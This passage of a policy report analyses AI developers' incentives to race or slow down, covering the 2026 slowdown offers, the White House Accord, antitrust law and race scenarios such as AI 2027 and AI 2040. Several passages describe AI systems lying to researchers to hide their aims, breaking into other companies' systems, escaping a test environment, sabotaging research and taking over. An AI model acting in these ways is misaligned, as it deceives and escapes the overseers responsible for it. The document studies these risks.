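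Each firm may also fear that its rival is a fanatic that will never stop. If the firms stop at an agreed moment, without waiting for proof, both can be safe. But when news of a stop arrives faster, each firm is more tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, because the wait is shorter. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. An agreed stop can work if news of a rival's stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. With an average delay between about 0.6 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will follow so quickly.

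A small improvement in monitoring can therefore be worse than none, while a large one helps. This result holds only when trust is low and the hazard is extreme, so it is not a general argument for secrecy. It suggests that developers should agree on how each will respond to the information they share, as well as on sharing it.

### What these models leave out

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models only two firms. Fudenberg and Koh explain in their other paper that more than two could also coordinate on stopping if they observe each other perfectly, because each firm knows the rest will see it stop, and the last one left also prefers to stop. If observation is delayed, having more firms adds steps at which coordination can fail. In the newer model, neither firm can speed up safety progress, so there is no free-riding on safety research.

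The model also has no new entrants. A newcomer that starts far behind adds no danger at first, because the hazard depends only on the frontier, but the existing firms' restraint makes the frontier easier to reach. Once the newcomer catches up, restraint holds only if it prefers pacing too. A low-cost open-weight developer with little to lose from a disaster might not, and the older firms would then have to decide whether to keep waiting.

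Perhaps the model's most serious omission is that firms can misjudge the hazard. The firms in the model know exactly where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to exceed it, while real developers disagree about both. If the true hazard is 8% but one firm believes it is 3%, that firm will race, although both firms would gain by pacing. Such a mistake is more likely when there are more firms. If each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly placing the hazard below the first cutoff, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two firms and 41% with five.

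## Offers to slow down: sincere restraint, cheap talk or an attempt to burden rivals

In 2026 the heads of the largest American developers said publicly that they wanted to slow down. In a stag hunt, a developer will hold back only if it expects its rivals to do the same, so it has to decide whether to believe them. An offer to slow down may be sincere, empty, or an attempt to obtain rules that hurt rivals more than the company proposing them.

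### What each motive predicts

A costly signal is an action that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would find it too expensive. Suppose a developer gains 5 if regulators, recruits and rivals believe that it cares about safety, and a sincere developer also values the extra time for safety work at 4. If a delay costs 8 in lost business, a sincere developer gains 1 overall and an insincere one loses 3, so only the sincere one delays. A delay distinguishes them only if it costs between 5 and 9, because both would accept a smaller loss of business and neither would accept a larger one.

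Cheap talk is a statement without such a cost. It can still be informative when nobody gains by lying, as when two friends agree where to meet. But developers have a reason to lie. With the stag hunt payoffs given earlier, a developer that intends to rush gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival rushes. It therefore wants its rival to be careful whatever it plans to do itself, so it will promise care either way. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990. Developers have an even stronger reason to lie in a prisoner's dilemma.

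A company raises its rivals' costs when it backs rules that hurt them more than itself. Suppose the law required an audit costing $50 million a year. That would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in October 2026, but 5% of the revenue of a company with sales of $1 billion. The larger company could profit from the rule even after paying for its own audit, because some smaller competitors would drop out of the market.

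We would expect a sincere developer to act before anyone forces it to, and to accept rules that burden it more than its rivals. If the offer is only talk, we would expect endorsements without dates or amounts, and no change in behaviour. A developer trying to burden its rivals should ask for rules that match what it already does and resist any that threaten its lead. But a sincere developer would also want everyone to adopt its own precautions, so asking for rules that match its current practice is weak evidence of either motive. The most useful evidence is how a developer responds to the rules that would burden it most.

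### From the July petition to Amodei's essay

The employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which lists 1,171 signatories, asked Washington to back work with other countries on the means of controlling how fast automated AI development goes. It sought the ability to slow down later and committed no company to anything. But the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

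John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Such knowledge can help in a stag hunt, where mistrust is the obstacle to cooperation. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved.

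On 12 September, Amodei went further and wrote in an essay that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July had behaved like a fanatical collective. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

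The plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to admitting evaluators. The evaluators would not slow the company down, though they could make a later promise to slow down easier to check.

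Amodei also limited how far the slowdown should go. In a passage of the essay that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei warns that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

### What the rivals replied

Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon, and in the evening Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Neither Musk nor Hassabis promised to do anything. Musk's reply was the most surprising, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

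According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would have them too. Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Giving up the share sale may have been a less costly signal than it seemed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was instead seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. OpenAI's revenue also fell short of its projections that autumn, which would have made it a poor time to sell shares.

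On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents. It also listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals. OpenAI wants to use that researcher for alignment work, so the two aims can coexist, but automated research is also what Amodei and the petitioners wanted to pace.

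### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces at length, requires four layers of control:

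1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. Their commitments apply whether or not the law comes to require them, so on paper no company may stop honouring them because a rival has. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it only "morally binding". It also sets no limit on the speed of development.

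The signatures are weak evidence of sincerity because the companies were under pressure to sign something. In a poll that month, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Members of Congress were also calling for action. A company with no interest in safety could have signed hoping to avoid a stricter law.

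Even the accord's supporters disagreed about what it had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. If Congress takes Sacks' view, the accord could make binding rules less likely.

### The announcements of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in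 new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

The 14-day wait may matter more than the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects of both with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the takeoff, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar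 work by about four.

Even a 14-day wait before using a new model delays a company's research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research 30% faster, they could have done those 14 days of work in 10.8 days, so the company loses 3.2 days. These losses add up over successive models and grow as AI does more of the research.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that the wait applied to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland supports the idea but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

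Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training, or whether it delayed at all. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Even during a real pause, Anthropic could use its chips for other work. Its third-quarter results included $5 billion of short-term computing costs, which suggests that it had plenty of such work.

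The delay is inconclusive as a signal of sincerity, because an insincere company might have accepted it too. As a rough calculation, six weeks of revenue at Anthropic's October rate is about $9.3 billion. If the next model would have raised sales by 10%, the delay cost about $0.9 billion, plus any ground lost to OpenAI. But Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to Basu. At that size, a reputation for prudence that raised the share price by 0.1% would be worth $2 billion. The delay is still better evidence than anything the executives said in September, because Anthropic gave up something that its rivals could use.

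A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time, but developers would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026).

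These rules depend on other developers adopting them, but OpenAI also reported taking two steps alone. It said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, even though this weakened its competitive position. It also said it had published a record of its perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text, to give developers a common measure of progress. If the pause was the one that followed the July break-ins, it is weaker evidence of restraint, because OpenAI was reacting to a failure it could hardly ignore.

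| Offer | Promised or done regardless of rivals | Depends on others | Cost to those making it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July petition | Nothing | Government support for pacing tools | Almost none |
| Amodei, September | Embedded evaluators | Common standards, speed limits, talks with China | Less secrecy |
| Altman, September | Embedded evaluators | Federal safety standards | Less secrecy; share sale put off |
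| Musk and Hassabis, September | Nothing | Everything | None |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Any later law | Running the controls and audits |
| Amodei, November | Training delay of at least six weeks; trial of a 14-day wait | Legal wait of 60 to 90 days; other binding rules | Days or weeks of progress |
| OpenAI, November | A pause and published perplexity scores | Capability limits and safety checks | Ground lost during the pause |

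### Who else slowed down?

Coverage of the November announcements describes delays only at Anthropic and OpenAI, although Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had signed the accord, and Hassabis and Musk had endorsed pacing. The three companies may have slowed down privately.

No Chinese developer signed the accord, and Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei writes in his second essay that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his argument, that lead is roughly the most time they could gain by slowing down without an agreement with China. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

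### The charge of regulatory capture

On the night Amodei published his first essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it) or an election-season ploy.

Sacks' test is too strict, because a sincere developer that doubted its rivals would join in could still fail it. Anthropic later slowed down a little without a law, which partly answers the dare, but a few days or weeks is far less than the year or two that Amodei had said would be valuable.

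*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a better argument for the capture charge because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that it comes second to commercial ambition. In Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed slowing down, all its proposals would benefit Anthropic, and it could revise them whenever they got in its way. Anthropic's record on the promise to pause supports the last point. Karpf would rather see the government enforce existing law more aggressively than let the industry design its own oversight.

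Some of Anthropic's proposals fit the theory of raising rivals' costs. A law requiring embedded evaluators would add little burden for Anthropic, which has already begun working with them, while its competitors would have to catch up. A uniform slowdown would also preserve developers' relative positions, so a leader would keep its customers for longer.

Other proposals don't fit that theory well. A company seeking protection would normally want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and gives anyone who complies immunity from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both, according to Mowshowitz, and argues that states should remain free to go further in most areas. Amodei would also let the government block dangerous models that a company uses only internally.

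The waiting period could hurt the leader most. Anthropic's version applies to models that advance the frontier, so if the law used the same wording, a rival that only matched the frontier could use its new model immediately. During a wait of 60 to 90 days, a rival two months behind might catch up. Someone trying to preserve Anthropic's lead would probably not choose this rule.

The timing of the share offerings is harder to interpret. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic went ahead in November. A warning that AI swarms might soon take over the internet can make a company's products seem powerful, but it can also frighten investors, and a promise to slow down can lower the growth they expect. The second essay came out less than two weeks after the shares began trading, too late to affect demand for the offering.

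OpenAI's influence on the accord deserves similar scrutiny. Brockman signed it for the company. The Straits Times reported that he and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The public has reason to be suspicious when a large donor helps to agree on rules for his own industry, though this doesn't show that the donation bought lenient terms.

### Why antitrust law can forbid a joint slowdown

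Antitrust law protects customers by making companies compete. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, American courts normally hold the agreement illegal without asking whether it did any good. An agreement among AI developers to train models more slowly or release them later could look like a limit on output, because customers would wait longer for better products while the companies spent less on competing. Customers who lost money could sue for three times their losses.

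Good intentions are a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would set off a race to the bottom and lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The Court rejected the argument. Courts have some reason to distrust agreements between competitors to hold back. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, a joint slowdown that would have made people less safe. The carmakers settled without a trial.

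The authorities judge joint safety standards case by case, so the accord's regular meetings on standards are probably less legally risky than a shared cap on the speed of training. Amodei accepted in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. An exemption proposed in the US Senate could remove this risk if it became law. Altman said in mid-September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. A company doesn't need one to use evaluators or to delay its own work, but a joint speed limit might still require one.

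US antitrust law also allows companies to jointly ask the government for a law that would slow them all down, even if it would reduce competition, and obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy. Even sincere developers therefore have a reason to take their proposals to the government rather than to one another, which makes these developers harder to distinguish from companies seeking favourable rules.

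Conditional commitments may carry their own legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, for using a call with investors to signal to its main rival that it would end a price war if the rival cooperated. Such an offer can be a problem even if the rival doesn't accept it. A developer that publicly offers to slow down if its competitors do the same could face a similar complaint, although it would have a better defence than a company trying to raise prices.

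## Scenarios of how a race could unfold

If the companies can't agree to limit their pace and no government makes them, the race will continue, and several groups of forecasters have written scenarios of where it could lead. A scenario follows one possible course of events step by step. It can show that each player has a believable reason for each move, and which decisions would have led to a different outcome. Larsen's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) argues that a plan is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked through it concretely even once.

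Describing a scenario doesn't establish how probable it is. If a scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole sequence has only an 11% chance of happening. Extra detail makes a scenario more convincing but less probable. However, the ending can be much more likely than the full sequence, because other paths may lead to it.

### AI 2027: race or slow down

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says the team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

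The main players are OpenBrain (a fictional American company in the lead), its Chinese rival, and their two governments. OpenBrain moves first by building AI mainly to speed up its own research. China responds by pooling its researchers and computing power and stealing one of OpenBrain's models.

The story branches when OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them about research into how AI systems work internally. They suspect the finished research would have exposed the AI's real aims. The news leaks and causes an outcry. A small group of executives and officials must then choose between carrying on and going back to a less capable model. The evidence is frightening but speculative, China is only a few months behind, and the people deciding would lose power by slowing down. Like the players in Tan's preemption model, they fear a disaster but also fear coming second.

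In the race ending, they carry on, the AI designs a successor loyal to it, and AI systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the slowdown ending, they shut down the suspect model, bring in outside researchers and build systems that people can monitor more easily. Humanity survives, but a handful of people control the most powerful technology in history.

The two endings of *AI 2027* don't have equal standing as forecasts. The race ending came from repeatedly asking what would happen next, without aiming for any particular result. The slowdown ending was added afterwards to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. *AI 2027* also describes much of the work behind it as guesswork.

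By the time the authors published the scenario, even its date was earlier than their own median estimates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the co-author Scott Alexander suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, which means that about four out of five possible futures would be slower. The forecasts have since moved in both directions:

- In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had.
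- In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group, moved the median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts slightly again.
- In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

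The November revision relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, which would put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4%. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so the next revision could also be large.

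All these revisions concern how soon the decision arrives and give little indication of what the people in charge would choose. The nearest real case so far is OpenAI's response when its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026. OpenAI paused training and later released Astra, which fits neither of the story's endings. The incident was also much harder to dismiss than the ambiguous evidence in the story.

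### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described how states might restrain one another without an agreement. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The main players are the United States and China. If one starts an all-out project to dominate AI alone, the other responds with sabotage, which could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The three authors think sabotage is easy enough that this threat already exists.

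What happens next depends on how the first state responds to the threat. It may give up its bid, which would make an attack unnecessary. It may instead hide the project, or retaliate after an attack.

The attraction of this scheme is that it doesn't depend on trust. It lowers the payoff from rushing, which is what a prisoner's dilemma requires. But the threat must be believable. Suppose a state gains G if its bid succeeds and loses L if its rival wrecks the project. Let v be the probability that the rival notices in time, and a the probability that it then attacks successfully. The threat deters the bid only if

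va > G/(G + L).

If G and L are equal, va must exceed 50%, and this threshold rises as the prize grows. A rival that is 70% likely to notice and 70% likely to attack successfully falls just short of 50%, at 49%.

Detection is difficult because a bid for dominance can look like ordinary business. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or designing the next model. False alarms are a problem too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid, and intelligence agencies recognise 90% of real bids but also mistake ordinary work for a bid 10% of the time. About two thirds of their alarms would then be false, and acting on a false alarm would mean attacking a country that had done nothing unusual.

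The other serious objection is the risk of escalation. Nuclear retaliation answers an unmistakable attack, whereas a state that attacks a rival's AI project strikes first, on the basis of a judgement about the rival's research. A cyberattack may only delay the project, while bombing a data centre on the territory of a nuclear power could start a war. Rivals will believe the threat only if the government making it is willing to risk such a war, which would be a different catastrophe from the one it is trying to prevent.

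The threat of sabotage can also change the race it is supposed to prevent. It gives each state a reason to disperse and conceal its projects, which lowers v, and to finish before its rival is ready to strike. Deterrence by sabotage becomes less reliable as both sides adapt, so it seems most useful as a backstop while they negotiate a better arrangement.

### AI 2040: a deal that neither side has to trust

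The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a plan for a US–China agreement held together by a more elaborate threat. The project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040. The project chose to have American leaders make only good decisions, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so.

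The story branches between 2029 and 2031, after AI has disrupted jobs and alarmed policymakers. According to the summary in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the alternatives to a deal are sabotage, a shorter slowdown, an open race and a complete shutdown. The American president acts first by proposing joint regulation to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says China might accept because it shares many of the same fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

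The two countries then take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them all into data centres that both can inspect. Only a few companies design or make such chips, and most existing ones are in enormous buildings that are hard to hide. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country that secretly kept the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Equipment to monitor what the chips are doing doesn't exist yet, but they think it would take only one or two years to develop.

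Companies keep building AI under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. They must also publish their research, which removes much of the reward for discovering something first. Gan's racing model supports this requirement, because developers in the model slow down without any agreement if they publish every finding immediately. In the mid-2030s the countries pause AI capability at about the level of the most brilliant people and spend several years using systems at that level to work on alignment.

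Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to wait much longer than that. Arms control agreements break down, as the nuclear agreement with Iran did after barely two years. Cheaper chips and better algorithms might also eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to track.

#### The problem of accumulated computing power

The plan slows software progress but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so a hidden stock of old chips matters less over time. After the first hundredfold increase, the missing 1.5% would be about 0.015% of the declared total.

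But the declared chips become far more dangerous if the deal collapses. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. The first hundredfold increase therefore makes it 25 times faster, and the second makes it about 600 times faster. Progress that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

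The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter cheating. Under the plan, American data centres are located in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and their chips stop working unless China keeps sending encrypted permission. Chinese data centres are located in Canada, within easy reach of the United States, and need American permission in the same way. If either country cheats, the other can destroy the cheating country's machines.

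Forethought doubts that bombing a cheater's data centres would work quickly enough. The cheater could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before the bombs fell, so even a few days of hesitation might be too long. A third strong player also complicates the threat. If Europe catches up and puts some of its data centres within reach of China and others within reach of the United States, neither country can stop Europe alone, and China and Europe could cheat together.

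An even harder problem is that the victim might not carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation, which keeps both sides from attacking in a nuclear standoff, could here keep a country from punishing a cheater, because the cheater would destroy that country's data centres in return. The problem is worse for China, because an exchange of attacks would widen the American lead in computing power. By the plan's own figures, the United States would have 1.75 times China's computing power in 2040, but ten times if only the reserves in storage survived. To prevent a quick recovery, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and expect to lose its own. A new leader who thought the danger of AI was exaggerated might also prefer to race.

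Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the threat without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also leave nobody to stop an attack after a false alarm. A better suggestion is to start by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that turned out to be the wrong choice, whereas persuading them to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of chips would be much harder. However, software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought is still sympathetic to the plan as a whole.

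*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum post, makes the more basic complaint that although inspection reveals what each country is doing, the plan has no proper procedure for deciding what to forbid. In the story, a training method becomes illegal once most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The post objects that this merely lets well-informed countries threaten one another. Countries could therefore follow every inspection rule and still come into conflict over the next increase in the ceiling.

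### A race that moves out of sight

Restraint could also fail without anyone breaking a treaty. In November 2026 Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models, which were far more powerful than the public ones. Neither company had announced such a policy.

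In this scenario, the leading developers compete while governments and customers watch from outside. One developer first withholds its best model from customers and uses it to build the next one. Its rivals can no longer judge its progress from its products. They may assume that it has stopped advancing, or they may suspect a large hidden lead and withhold their own best models to speed up their own research. What happens next depends on whether the first developer lets anyone check what it is doing internally.

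Withholding a model has safety benefits. Criminals can't misuse a model they can't reach, and competitors can't learn from its answers. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A misaligned model could still sabotage research, escape, or influence its successor, as the AI in *AI 2027* does.

Secrecy also hides more when progress is faster. If a developer is advancing at twice its historical rate, withholding a model for six months conceals as much progress as withholding one for a year used to. Fudenberg and Koh found that longer delays of this kind make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

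Commercial pressure limits a developer's ability to keep its best model hidden, but perhaps not by much. A company with computing bills like Anthropic's needs something to sell, but it could sell smaller models that the hidden one helped build. These might be good enough to keep customers from leaving, and the sales would fund the secret development without revealing how far it had progressed.

### What happens when people act out a race

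Role-playing games provide some evidence about how people behave at such branching points. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising that facilitators ran over four years. In this workshop, present and future decision-makers play the leaders of governments and technology companies. Unlike participants in the laboratory race, they can negotiate, spy on one another and change their goals.

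Racing recurred and tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity was often decisive, since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. Unexpected crises could also change the course of a game. Good endings almost always required coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete, and nothing in the games suggests that they would coordinate in time by default.

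These patterns are facilitators' observations, which are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Facilitators also decide how players' moves turn out and when a crisis strikes, so if they believe that races end badly, the games will probably reflect that belief. Players may take more risks than real leaders because nothing is at stake, or cooperate more because they know what the workshop is meant to teach. *AI 2040* also drew on role-playing exercises, so agreement between such games and the written scenarios is not fully independent confirmation.

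### How much time restraint would have

The scenarios differ most in how long the other players have to react.

| Scenario | Defections needed for restraint to fail | How soon others would notice | Can the leader afford to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | One: the leader carries on, or its rival refuses to slow down | Possibly months, through spying or a leak | For a few months at most |
| Threatened sabotage | One bid that its rival misses or dares not attack | Uncertain, and later as projects go into hiding | Yes, if it can detect and stop a rival's bid |
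| *AI 2040* | One country, if the other doesn't respond in time | Within hours or days, if monitoring works | For about a decade, with less margin for error as chips accumulate |
| Internal use | One developer | Perhaps only at release, unless someone inside reports it | It may not know whether it is leading |

In all four scenarios, a single defector is enough to undermine restraint, so adding more well-behaved players does not by itself make restraint safe. Restraint can survive a defector if others can notice and respond before the defector wins. In *AI 2040*, a project using hidden chips needs more than ten years to win, so even slow inspectors could catch it. But a country that seized its declared data centres in 2040 might need less than a day, so a response delayed by a weekend would come too late.

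The same comparison explains why internal use is worrying even though it involves no attack or broken treaty. Rivals take longer to notice it, and automated research helps a leader get too far ahead to catch sooner. A leader that wanted to wait would have to find out how far its rivals had got, and the rivals would have to find out how far the leader had got.

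## Detecting these behaviours from public evidence

Rivals and governments can respond to a developer that cuts its precautions only if they notice, and from outside they see only what the company does. Whether a developer is racing, free-riding or defecting depends partly on its motives and, for the first two, also on what it would do if its rivals behaved differently. Nobody can observe either of these directly, so every public sign of these behaviours has other possible explanations.

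| Behaviour | Public signs it predicts | Other explanations | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing to the bottom | Shorter tests, late safety documents, launches close to a rival's | Faster automated tests; a minor model; carelessness unrelated to rivals | Whether precautions recover when a rival falls behind or a rule binds everyone |
| Free-riding | Little safety research of its own, heavy use of other companies' methods | Disbelief in the risk; unpublished work; lack of money | Whether the company does more when others do less |
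| Defection | Breaking or dropping a promise while rivals keep theirs | New evidence about the risk; ambiguous wording; an honest mistake | How much notice it gave, what reasons it recorded at the time, and what it gained from others' restraint |

Companies rarely publish their internal reasons, and competition at the frontier has hardly eased since 2023, so the evidence needed to tell these explanations apart is usually missing.

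### Testing time and launch dates

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, using automated tools and testing near-final versions of its models.

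Automation could explain part of the cut in testing time. Tests would have to run about 26 times as fast to fit six months' work into a week. That is plausible for putting thousands of questions to a model, but less so for human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model it assessed.

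OpenAI was also releasing models more often than when it released GPT-4. A company that spends one month testing each of six models does as much testing in total as one that spends six months on a single model. Hours of expert work, or the number of dangerous abilities tested, would therefore be better measures than days per model. If competition caused the cut, we would expect testing time to shrink when a rival's launch was near and to recover afterwards.

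The date of a launch can be a sign of racing. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) and another group filed seven lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o in a hurry without proper testing. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings.

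Close launch dates are weak evidence because they often happen by chance. Suppose a company has three main rivals, each launching something notable 12 times a year on random dates. About 26% of the company's own launches would then fall within a day of a rival's. Even a deliberate clash may be harmless. Google had announced its conference well in advance, so OpenAI could have planned its tests around that date. A company that holds back a finished model to upstage a rival also has more time for testing.

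### Late and missing safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It had promised such reports at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). On 2 April Google said that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were coming.

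Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. The card did not mention outside testers until Google revised it on 28 April, and the revision did not name them, according to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Google published a longer report in late June.

Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust", and Google replied that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025).

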